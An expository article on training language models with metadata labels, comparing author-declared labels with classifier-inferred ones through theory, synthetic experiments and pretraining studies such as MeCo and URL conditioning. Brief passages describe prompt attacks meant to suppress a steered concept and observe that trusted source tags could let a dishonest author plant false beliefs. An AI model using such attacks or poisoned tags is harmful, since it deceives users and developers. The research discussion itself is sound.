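# Training language models on labels declared by authors and on labels inferred from the text

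## Three origins of document labels, and how a model is trained on them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of documents, mostly from the web, and usually give it only the text itself. Researchers can also supply information about each document, such as its web address, a star rating, a toxicity score, or a note that it is satire, a practice they call metadata conditioning. Its main attraction is that a user can later request a certain kind of text by giving its label. Labels also let a model learn from text that nobody wants it to imitate, because they distinguish that text from the rest.

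A document's label can come from its writer or from a classifier. The writer knows what the document is for but may misreport it. A classifier's label isn't biased by self-interest, but it is based only on the text. A developer choosing between the two would want to know which kind of label makes a model easier to steer, and which keeps its output closer to the values the developer intends.

### How a label enters training

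Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model reads a document as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a document $x$ of $n$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, $p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, where $x_{<i}$ is the tokens before token $i$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that product. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, which raises the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The loss does not distinguish good text from bad, so the model learns to continue insults as well as encyclopedia entries.

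A label $c$ changes each step to $p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$. The simplest way to supply it is as a prefix. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and a blank line before the text of each training document. The label can also be a control token, a single special symbol that the developers add to the vocabulary. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, automatically scored each sentence, or each line of computer code. They put a "good" token before segments that reached a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. In their experiments, labeling segments worked substantially better than giving each document one label.

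Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the effect with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels has to average over the two sources. Let $w$ be the probability that the text so far comes from Wikipedia, as the model estimates it. The model's probability for the next token $x_i$ is then

$$w \cdot p(x_i \mid \text{Wikipedia}, x_{<i}) + (1 - w) \cdot p(x_i \mid \text{Reddit}, x_{<i})$$

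A few Reddit-like sentences in a prompt can lower $w$ and make the output's style more like Reddit's. If a label states the source, the prediction no longer depends on $w$, so whoever writes the prompt can't influence the output in this way.

Developers must also decide whether the label's tokens count towards the loss. Gao and colleagues exclude them (loss masking) because including them slightly hurt results in early trials, so their model is trained to use labels but not to produce them. Korbak and colleagues count the control tokens, so their model also learns to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a large model with a string before each training example that gave its content type, language, domain and source. They counted this string in the loss for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens and masked it afterwards,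 on the hypothesis that the model had by then learned to use it.

The label's position also matters. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) excludes labels placed before the text from the loss but includes labels placed after it, so the model is also trained to predict them. A label after the text helps the model learn but gives the user no control, because it cannot guide text that comes before it.

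Castillo and colleagues keep the label out of the text stream and encode it with a separate network. The text-generating network can use that encoding but cannot change it. Their labels come from the internal features of another language model, which they condensed into 844 units of meaning. Each short segment of training text has a list of units that are present or absent. They estimate that labelling a dataset large enough for a single pass would take around half as much computation as the pretraining run. Web addresses, by contrast, are already included in most web collections.

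To use a label after training, a user puts it where it appeared in the training documents. Users of Gao and colleagues' model type a domain name before the prompt. The name can be invented, like Gao and colleagues' factquizmaster.com. Korbak and colleagues' model starts generating from the "good" token. A model trained only on labelled text does worse without a label, so developers either finish with a cooldown, a final period of training on unlabelled text, or omit the label from some of the data throughout training. Fan and colleagues omit it 10% of the time.

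### Who or what supplies the label

If a writer publishes an article titled "Ministry to Ration Laughter from January" on a humour site, the article can carry labels of three origins.

| Origin | Supplied by | Label on the article |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The writer or publisher | "Satire" |
| Recorded as provenance | The software that collects the page | The site's address and the date of collection |
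| Inferred | A classifier, language model or outside annotator | Topic: politics. Format: news article. Educational value: 1 out of 5 |

The inferred labels in the table follow real schemes. Fan and colleagues use a 0-to-5 score for educational value, which comes from a statistical model fitted to 410,000 web samples that a language model had graded. They also use classifiers that sort documents into 24 topics and 24 formats.

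Readers can try to infer intent as well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring news intent and its application*, had annotators judge 12,959 news articles on each article's stance, its author's aim, whether the reporting was fair and whether the intent was harmful. Their scheme puts parody under "psychological fulfillment". An annotator who saw the joke in the laughter article would choose that category, but one who missed it might choose political interest and mark the piece as harmful. An honest writer's own tag would settle the matter. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared authors' own emotion labels with guesses by other people and by language models, and found significant limitations in both sets of guesses.

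An intent label describes what a document is meant to do, such as inform, persuade, joke or tell a fictional story. Not every author-declared label is an intent label. A reviewer who gives a product five stars declares an opinion of it, but the rating doesn't show whether the review is meant to inform other buyers or to promote the seller.

Some labels have mixed origins, and web addresses are the most important case. A crawler records the address, but the publisher chose it. The domain name is hard to fake. For example, a crawler can collect a page from Wikipedia only if the page is on Wikipedia's servers. The publisher can write anything in the rest of the address. Fan and colleagues note that the domain usually corresponds to the page's format and quality, while the rest of the address often briefly summarizes the page.

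Authors also choose a subreddit, one of the topical forums that make up Reddit, but they do so by deciding where to post, and the site records the decision. Posting in r/jokes comes close to declaring an intent to joke, while a post in r/politics has a declared subject and audience but may be meant to inform, persuade or mock. Most hashtags also name a topic, though a few, such as #sarcasm, show how the words are meant.

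### CTRL, an early model with mixed labels

One early system used all of these kinds of label except the purely inferred one. For *CTRL* (2019), Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce Research trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text. They took its labels, called control codes, from structure that came with the text. The first token of every training sequence names a domain, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. Subreddits also have codes, which the researchers named themselves, choosing "Horror" for r/nosleep and "Diet" for r/keto. Other codes appear within the text. Web pages begin with their address, and Amazon reviews include the word "Rating:" with the reviewer's score from 1.0 to 5.0.

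The rating code shows the effect most clearly. Given "Reviews Rating: 5.0" and no other prompt, the model wrote of a hair product that "it is the best thing on my hair". Given "Reviews Rating: 1.0", it complained about a flimsy case, "a complete waste of money". In both samples the model then added another rating line with the same score and a second review, because ratings had been ordinary text in its training data. A document's recorded source also influenced the output. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush when the address was dated 2007, Obama when it was dated 2014 and Trump when it was dated 2018.

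These single samples show that the codes can work, but not how often they do. Keskar and colleagues also did not compare how well the reviewers' ratings and the source names steered the model.

A model that predicts text $x$ from a code $c$ can also rank the codes for a given text, because Bayes' rule gives $p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$. When they ranked codes this way, the top match for the sentence "Global warming is a lie." was r/unpopularopinion. Removing only the full stop changed the top match to r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations. A model trained on recorded labels can therefore also supply inferred ones.

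### Measuring steerability and value adherence

Steerability is how strongly and reliably a model's output changes as intended when the user changes the label. To measure it, an experimenter holds the prompt fixed, varies the label, and scores both the property that should change and the properties that should not. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) treats each text as a point in a space whose axes are properties such as reading level and length. The user's request sets a target point, and the steering error is the gap between the target and the output. Part of the error is miscalibration, meaning too much or too little movement in the requested direction. The rest is side effects, as when a label for simpler language also makes the text much shorter. The paper found that side effects were pervasive even in strong models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests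 for broader damage by comparing each steered model with its unsteered version on language quality, general capabilities and safety.

Castillo and colleagues test the "reliably" in the definition by having an attacker add text to the prompt to suppress a requested concept. A language model then scores from 0 to 2 how far the reply expresses that concept. Under one automated attack, their 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its concept score, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a more capable model that received the concept as an ordinary instruction, kept 26%. Because those two models differ in much besides the labels, better evidence comes from a pair of 400-million-parameter models with the same data and training recipe. After attacks through the prompt, the one with a label channel scored 1.25 to 1.50 and the one without scored at most 0.83. However, attacks that write directly into the model's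 internals weakened the steering about as much as they weakened other methods.

Value adherence is how consistently the output keeps to stated standards, such as not being toxic. It differs from steerability, because a model that turned abusive whenever a user set the label to "bad" would be very steerable but would adhere poorly to that standard. Korbak and colleagues measure adherence by scoring 4,096 samples from the model and averaging the results, which they call a misalignment score. For toxicity, each sample's score is the probability a classifier gives that the text is toxic; for privacy, it is the number of personal details per character; for code, it is the number of style violations per character. They also examine the worst samples and the replies to hostile prompts, because an average can hide rare but serious failures.

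In this method, the scorer that labelled the training sentences also graded the output, so a model could do well by learning the scorer's errors. A comparison of declared and inferred labels would therefore favour the inferred ones unless the grader was independent of both.

### The nearest matched comparisons

No one appears to have compared a language model trained on author-declared labels with an otherwise identical one trained on inferred labels. The closest experiment with text, in *Multi-Domain Neural Machine Translation* (Tars and Fishel, 2018), concerns translation between English and Estonian. Tars and Fishel tagged each training sentence with the collection it came from, such as parliamentary proceedings, film subtitles or Wikipedia. For a second model, they discarded those tags and used an algorithm to sort the sentences into 16 clusters by similarity. They scored the translations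 with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

The known sources scored higher than the automatic tags in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. For parliamentary text translated into English, the scores were 36.2 and 36.0, and the difference was not statistically significant. For Wikipedia text translated into Estonian, however, the automatic tags scored 11.1, below the 11.8 of a model with no tags.

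In a further trial using only Wikipedia, Tars and Fishel found that the site's own categories were often misleading about content, so they assigned subjects to about 10,000 articles they could label confidently and trained a classifier to label the rest. A model trained with these labels scored 25.8, compared with 26.0 for one with 12 automatic clusters and 23.6 for one without tags. In this trial, having a tag mattered far more than where the tag came from. However, the known tags in the main experiment recorded where each text came from and were not declared by its author.

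A comparison from image generation research points the other way. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) trained one model on the captions that came with its images, and an otherwise matching model on a half-and-half mix of those captions and machine-written ones. On GenEval, a test of how well pictures match their prompts, the first model scored 43.27% and the second 49.78%. The gain was largest for details that people tend to leave out of captions. Accuracy in positioning objects rose from 6.5% to 18%, while accuracy on simple colours fell slightly.

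Machine-made labels can therefore be better than human ones when the human ones are sparse. It is doubtful how far this applies to intent. GenEval tests colours, counts and positions, which a captioning system can check against the picture, but a writer's purpose is often absent from the text.

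## Theory and synthetic-language experiments on what a label adds

There is no direct comparison of declared and inferred labels to rely on, so the argument for either kind starts from probability theory. Experiments on artificial text can test parts of that theory because their designers control what each label means.

### How a label changes a prediction

The formula for a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit extends to any number of sources or intents. If $f$ is the kind of document, an unlabelled model's prediction is

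$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_f p(f \mid x_{<i})\; p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, f)$$

The first factor is the weight of each kind, and a correct label leaves only the second, $p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, f)$.

Suppose the text so far makes it 70% likely that a document is an encyclopedia article and 30% likely that it is satire. The next word has a probability of 0.9 of being a particular word if the document is an encyclopedia article and 0.1 if it is satire. Without a label, the model gives that word a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. With a label, it gives 0.9 or 0.1. If the word appears, Bayes' rule raises the probability of an encyclopedia article to 0.63/0.66, or about 95%, so the label matters less for the words that follow.

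The standard measure of a label's value is conditional mutual information, written $I(X; F \mid C)$. It is the average number of bits by which the label $F$ reduces uncertainty about the coming text $X$ for a reader who already has the context $C$. In the example, uncertainty about whether the word will appear is 0.925 bits without the label and 0.469 bits with it, so the label is worth 0.456 bits. Castillo and colleagues prove that this quantity equals the difference between the lowest losses a model can reach with and without the label. If the model has to predict its own label from the context, the difference is zero.

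A label can lower an ideal model's total loss on a document by at most the number of bits in the label. A label for one of four equally common intents contains two bits, which is very little in a text of a thousand tokens. Even a perfect intent label would therefore barely lower the model's average loss, but it could determine whether the output is a report or a joke, so a small change in loss is weak evidence about steerability.

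### What only the author can supply

The main argument for declared labels concerns information about intent. Let $A$ be the author's intent, $T$ the text, and $g(T)$ the label that a classifier computes from the text. The argument uses a standard result called the data-processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state formally: computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with any other variable. For intent, this means

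$$I(g(T); A) \le I(T; A)$$

A reader with the text and unlimited computing power would therefore learn nothing more about the intent from the classifier's label. The inequality does not limit a declared label, because the author's knowledge does not come from the text. A label from an honest and precise author removes all the uncertainty about the intent that the text leaves, $H(A \mid T)$.

A label sometimes adds very little because a model can infer the same information from the text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state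 at the fifth statement identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

That is about as good as any reader could do. If the two sets of statements are equally large and do not overlap, an author who believes both will draw the first five statements from a single set one time in 16. Such an article looks exactly like the work of a one-sided author, and only a label from the author could tell the two apart. Since a third of the authors believe both sets, the best possible reader misjudges one article in 48, or about 2%.

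Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit came to track sentiment, and it predicted whether film reviews had positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy. Declared star ratings would have added little to that distinction, because reviewers usually want readers to understand their opinion. Declared labels can add the most when authors hide their purpose, as deadpan satirists and advertisers posing as customers do, but those advertisers are also the least likely to declare it.

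Mutual information is symmetric, so any part of the intent that cannot be inferred from the text also cannot help predict the text. Declared labels therefore do not necessarily lower the training loss more than inferred ones. If both schemes use the same categories with the same frequencies, a classifier's labels lower an ideal model's loss at least as much, because they depend only on the text.

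A declared label helps by changing which texts the model learns to associate with it. Among 100 articles of the same ambiguous kind, for example, 70 might be sincere news and 30 deadpan satire. A classifier that always chooses the more likely reading would label all 100 as news. A model trained on those labels would learn to treat them all as news, so a user who requests news would get stories of this kind too often. If authors declared their labels honestly, the 30 satires would be labeled satire. The theory therefore predicts that declared labels would improve steerability and value adherence on ambiguous material, even if the loss did not change.

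### Labels that repeat what the text implies

The data-processing inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which no language model has. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything the original does, since enough computation would break the code. But a reader with limited computing power cannot use that information until someone decrypts the message.

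They define usable information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to run. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest average loss that any of these predictors can reach on $Y$ when given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ the lowest without $X$. The usable information that $X$ gives about $Y$ is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

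$\mathcal{V}$-information equals ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only limited predictors, processing the input can increase the information available to them, as decrypting a message does. By the same reasoning, a small language model may miss irony that a larger classifier detects, and the classifier's label would then give the small model information it could not have extracted itself.

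Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend this reasoning to what a model learns during training. Their example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength from only the rules and practice against itself. In classical information theory, it gained almost no information, because the rules and the training procedure are both short. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. By this measure, computation can create structure for a model to learn. Epiplexity does not measure whether that structure is useful for a particular task, such as recognizing intent.

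These results weaken the case for declared labels, because a strong classifier can make use of faint clues in the text. Declared labels can still add information when an author's intent left no trace in the text, since a classifier cannot recover it.

### Labels that help a model learn

A label can also help a model learn from its training data, even if users never supply one afterwards. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with biographies of fictional people. Each biography gives six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, in sentences drawn from templates. They generated the facts at random, so they could calculate how many bits of knowledge a model had stored. Models trained only on these biographies stored about one bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times and about two bits after seeing it 1,000 times.

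They then mixed useful biographies with junk. One eighth of the training tokens came from biographies of a limited group of people, whose facts recurred. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once in training, so the model could learn practically nothing about them. In another version, they put a special token before every useful biography. The table compares the capacity for useful facts with that of a model trained on each fact 100 times without junk.

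| Times the model saw each useful fact | Loss of capacity without the token | Loss of capacity with the token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | None |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | Not reported |

The token worked without a preset meaning of "useful" because the model learned during training that biographies with the token were worth storing. Putting a token on all the junk worked as well. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that domain names would have the same effect on web text, since a model could learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge. The kind of junk mattered too. When the other seven eighths repeated the facts of only 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did without junk.

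The design of this experiment favours labels from outside the text. The same procedure generated both kinds of biography, so nothing in a single biography shows whether its subject will appear again. A classifier that judged each document separately could not have supplied the token. Real junk is often easier to recognize, so a classifier could label some of it.

Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, studied a more extreme case, in which the added context contains the rules of the task. The model must translate a string through a chain of artificial alphabets. At each step, it shifts the string by one character and then uses a phrasebook to replace each pair of characters with a pair from the next alphabet. After five steps, every output character depends on ten input characters. The model must output the final string without writing out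 the intermediate ones.

Zhu and colleagues first taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to apply whatever phrasebooks they placed in its context. They then fixed one set of phrasebooks and trained the model on translations with the relevant entries in context. They excluded those entries from the loss and omitted some of them at random. The model learned to translate without any entries, using about a tenth as many examples as a model trained only on inputs and answers. Omitting 20% of the entries throughout training was enough for the model to reach perfect accuracy when given no entries.

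The model learned the translation only if it had first learned to use phrasebooks, the entries were correct, and they were sometimes missing during training. When only one entry is missing, the error in the answer points to that entry, so the training update stores it in the right place. When more are missing, the updates become less accurate.

They also derived how the amount of training text must grow with the number of steps $d$ and the alphabet size $n$. Learning from inputs and answers alone takes at least $n^{\Omega(d)}$, which is exponential in the number of steps. With phrasebooks in the context, a search procedure needs only on the order of $n^6 d \log d$. The second result holds for a simplified model of the network. For ordinary gradient descent, they proved a comparable result only for two steps.

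A phrasebook contains much more information than a label such as "satire", so a label should not be expected to produce an exponential gain. The practical conditions for using extra context apply better to labels: the context has to be correct, the model has to be able to use it, and it has to be missing some of the time during training if the model is to work without it.

### Prompts without a label

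Training with labels can also do harm when the label is missing later. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed this with artificial grammars in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Each grammar starts from one symbol and replaces every symbol with two or three others, five times in a row. Each of these five levels has two possible sets of rules, which makes 32 grammars. The complete label has five parts, each identifying the set of rules used at one level.

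They trained one model without labels and others with the first part, first three parts or first five parts of the label. Half of the strings in the labelled training sets had blank labels. All the models then continued short or long unlabelled prompts, and a parser checked whether the completed strings were grammatical.

| Parts of the label in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
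|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The harm from detailed labels on very short prompts is far larger than any gain on long ones. The largest gain at 25 tokens is 6.8 percentage points, from the least detailed label. The complete label gives no clear benefit at any length.

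Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with the two factors of the mixture formula. Labels make it easier to learn how each kind of text continues, but they give the model less training in identifying the kind from the text. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal states. After five tokens, the classifiers performed near chance on the models trained with three or five parts of the label, and better on the unlabelled model. By 50 or 100 tokens, the difference had largely disappeared.

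This explanation is incomplete. A model that cannot tell which grammar it is reading should predict the early tokens less well, but Higuchi and colleagues report losses on unlabelled strings that match to within 0.0005 across all the models at every position they list. It is unclear how models with nearly identical predictions could differ so much in what they write. Small errors may build up when a model continues from its own output, which the loss on real strings does not measure.

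Experiments on real text show a milder version of the pattern. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with and without web addresses, and tested them on nine standard benchmarks with no addresses in the prompts. When each prompt contained five worked examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 and the one trained without them averaged 46.7. Without worked examples, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7. The benefit was larger with longer prompts, but training with addresses did not lower the average on short ones, even though only 10% of that model's training text lacked an address.

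The problem does not arise when the user supplies the label. In the grammar experiment, the loss was substantially lower when the test strings came with labels. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of text from different continents, found the same with real labels of regional origin. Models that had the labels in both training and testing had the lowest loss on every continent's test text. Short prompts pose the same danger for declared and inferred labels if the labels are equally detailed.

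### From labels that are always true to real ones

The labels in the main synthetic experiments are correct by construction. A grammar label is the rule that produced the string, and the source token marks every useful biography without error. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi point out that real metadata cannot describe natural language so completely. For example, an author's declared intent to inform does not determine the subject, the style or nearly any of the sentences.

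Real labels also contain mistakes. In the encyclopedia and satire example, suppose both labels are right 90% of the time, with random errors. A model that has learned this from its training data still gives some probability to the other kind of document. Given the label "encyclopedia", it assigns the next word a probability of 0.86, close to the 0.9 for a perfect label. Given the label "satire", it assigns 0.26, where a perfect label would give 0.1. Satire is rarer here, so a larger share of the documents labeled "satire" are mislabeled, and that label steers the model's predictions less well.

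A classifier's errors are concentrated in ambiguous documents, where a label can add the most information. An honest author's mistakes, such as ticking the wrong box, depend less on how ambiguous the text is. If the two kinds of label are equally accurate overall, declared labels should therefore be more useful on ambiguous texts such as deadpan satire, although none of these experiments tested that.

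Some evidence suggests that models learn how far to trust a label. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements of who each alias was. Every statement began with one of two tags, both random strings. Statements with the first tag agreed with a set of questions and answers in the training data, and statements with the second contradicted them. The model then trained on tagged statements about new aliases, without any questions and answers that confirmed or contradicted them. When it later answered questions, it relied more on the new statements with the first tag.

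The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew as the researchers made the tags more consistent guides to accuracy. It did not appear in every test. When asked directly who an alias was, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

When the tags were highly but not perfectly reliable, the model absorbed false statements with the trusted tag more than true statements with the distrusted one. A mostly accurate labelling system could therefore make its few false labels more damaging, and more attractive to an author who wants a model to learn something untrue.

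## Pretraining experiments comparing source addresses with labels computed from the text

Collections of web text usually record each page's address, so many experiments with labels on real documents start from addresses. Some also train models on labels that a classifier or language model computed from the text, and keep the rest of the training the same. These experiments compare information from outside the text with information drawn from it. None includes a label in which authors declare what a text is for, so they provide only indirect evidence about declared intent.

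### Training with domain names, then without them

Gao and colleagues named their method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". The models train on documents with domain names for the first 90% of training, then on new documents without them for the last 10%, the cooldown. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters, continues on the same schedule, so only the data changes.

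The MeCo experiments used models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on DCLM, a web collection already filtered by a quality classifier. The models took ten tests of knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples and no source address in each prompt. A standard model trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 55.7. The MeCo model, trained on the same amount of text with domain names added, averaged 56.7. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach that score, so adding domain names reduced the data required by a third, with almost no extra computation.

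For comparison, Gao and colleagues used a classifier to select documents instead of labelling them. A standard model trained on the best-rated 70% of a larger pool averaged 56.0, a gain of 0.3 points, compared with 1.0 from adding domain names. But the same classifier had already filtered DCLM once, so a second pass had less to remove. They do not claim that labelling is generally better than selection.

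The gain varied widely between tests. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and by 3.3 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. They fell by 1.6 on Social IQA, which asks about social situations. The average gain was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 for models with 3 billion and 8 billion. The 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 and 0.8 points when trained on two less heavily filtered web collections.

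Gao and colleagues were able to run each experiment only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last 10% of the standard model's training with three different sets of documents, and the averages had a standard deviation of 0.1. This leaves out any variation from the first 90%, so the real noise is probably larger. The gain appeared consistently across four model sizes and three collections, which is better evidence than any single score.

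The benefit did not appear in the loss. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better), was 13.3 for the MeCo model and 13.2 for the standard one. The standard model trained on 240 billion tokens reached 12.9 but did no better than MeCo on the tests.

A model trained with a domain name on every document averaged 50.3 when the prompts had none. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 37.2, compared with 64.8 for the standard model. Mixing in 10% unlabelled documents throughout training gave an average of 56.4, close to the 56.7 with a cooldown. Doubling the length of the cooldown made almost no difference, and tripling it lowered the average to 56.2.

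### Meaningless addresses and machine-written topics

An address could help because its name means something, because it groups pages from the same site, or because it contains information that the text lacks. Gao and colleagues trained more models to distinguish between these explanations.

| Label before each document | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
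| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Ending of the domain name | org | 56.2 |
| Domain name for the most common 2% of sites only | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Random string for each domain name | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic phrase written by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

The random strings have no meaning, but all pages from one site share the same string. Models trained with them scored the same as models trained with the real names, so the meaning of a label had no measurable effect on general learning. One possible explanation is that a model can discover which groups of documents are worth learning from, as Allen-Zhu and Li's model did when an arbitrary token was placed in front of useful biographies. Gao and colleagues also suggest that grouping may simply help a model organize what it learns, without judging quality.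 They did not test either explanation directly.

The results with topic phrases show that grouping by site is not necessary either. Gao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read up to the first 1,024 tokens of each document and write a short phrase for its subject and genre. Their instructions gave examples such as "restaurant advertisement" and "politics essay", so some phrases were probably close to inferred intent labels. By the data-processing inequality, such a phrase cannot add information about the author that the text lacks. Models trained with the phrases still scored within 0.1 points of those trained with real addresses, a difference too small to interpret.

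This does not make the two labels interchangeable. The model that wrote the phrases was five times as large as the one that trained on them, and may have made explicit some patterns that the smaller model would have missed. The tests also measured general knowledge, where an author's hidden purpose rarely matters.

Writing the phrases took about 1,500 hours of computation on graphics processors, roughly as much as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model once. Training a standard model on 240 billion tokens took 2,304 hours in total and reached about the same score, so for a single model, training for longer would take less computation. Labeling would take less computation per model if a developer used the same labels for several models or assigned them with a smaller classifier.

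Gao and colleagues did not test whether random strings or topic phrases could steer a model. Random strings would limit users, who could request a known site by looking up its string but could not invent a new string that meant anything.

### Steering with real and invented addresses

Real addresses consist largely of words, so a user can make up a new one. Gao and colleagues invented an address for each test, such as www.socialskillsassessment.com for Social IQA, and put it before the questions. They did not try alternatives first, which would have risked tuning the addresses to the tests. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, and the standard model's from 55.7 to 55.8. Training with addresses therefore made the model respond to invented ones, but the effect was small.

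Real sites had larger effects when the prompts contained no worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, the MeCo model scored 54.7 without an address, 60.9 with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The same order held on three other tests, with gaps of 4.0 to 4.6 points between the two sites. In their introduction, Gao and colleagues attribute an improvement of about 6 points to the invented address factquizmaster.com, but their detailed results list it under the real factmonster.com. They do not report how the standard model responded to the Fact Monster and 4chan addresses, so part of the effect may come from knowledge of the sites that a model would also gain from standard training.

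They also measured toxicity, which is closer to value adherence than test scores are. They generated 4,096 short texts from each model, with no prompt or with only en.wikipedia.org as the label, and scored them with Detoxify, a classifier trained on nearly 2 million human-rated comments. The Wikipedia address lowered the average toxicity of both models' output, but more so for MeCo. MeCo's labelled output was several times less toxic than the standard model's unlabelled output.

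This is a fair test because Detoxify had no part in the labelling. However, the test is narrow. The Wikipedia label specifies an encyclopedia article, and such articles are rarely abusive. A user who wanted a polite short story could not use the label without changing the genre. The texts also had no prompts, so the experiment does not show whether the label would still work in an insulting conversation or against a deliberate attempt to provoke abuse.

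### Addresses compared with classifiers' labels

A second group, Fan and colleagues, compared addresses with labels from classifiers in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* and took a less favourable view of the inferred labels. They gave some models the full address of each page. Others received either a quality score rounded to 3, 4 or 5, or one of 576 combinations of topic and format. When the prompts contained worked examples, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the score that the standard model reached after 100 billion.

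The inferred labels brought no such gain. With worked examples, the model trained with quality scores averaged 46.6, and the model trained with topics and formats averaged 46.7, the same as the standard model. Adding a quality score to the address lowered the average to 46.1, removing the address's benefit. Fan and colleagues suggest that the groups a model forms from addresses may conflict with the classifiers' groups.

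Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gain. Their model trained with addresses followed by a cooldown averaged 46.7, no better than the standard one. Their own method, which mixed in unlabelled documents throughout training, averaged 47.8. Gao and colleagues had found the cooldown slightly better than mixing. Fan and colleagues used different data, a different model and different testing software, any of which may explain why they did not reproduce the gain. They therefore replicated the benefit of addresses but not that of the cooldown schedule.

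All three labelled models improved when the prompts included a suitable label. The average rose by 0.8 points with a topic and format, 0.5 with an address and 0.4 with a quality score. The inferred topics and formats had not sped up learning, but the model had learned to use them.

### Amplifying a label's effect

A label may shift a model's predictions too little to be useful. Fan and colleagues strengthen the shift with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the scores to probabilities. With guidance, the model computes the scores twice, once with the label $c$ and once with an empty label $\varnothing$. The score used for generation is

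$$\ell_\gamma(x_i) = \ell(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \varnothing) + \gamma \left[\ell(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c) - \ell(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \varnothing)\right]$$

When $\gamma$ is 0, the label has no effect. When $\gamma$ is 1, the result is ordinary generation with the label, and larger values exaggerate the difference that the label makes. In terms of probabilities, the formula is equivalent to

$$p_\gamma(x_i) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \varnothing) \left(\frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \varnothing)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

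Suppose a medical term has a probability of 10% without the label and 20% with it, and the label leaves the proportions among all other tokens unchanged. Guidance with $\gamma = 1.5$ raises the term's probability to about 27%, and $\gamma = 4$ raises it to about 74%. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the probability of the label given the text so far and the new token. The ratio measures how well each token fits the label, so the method needs no separate classifier.

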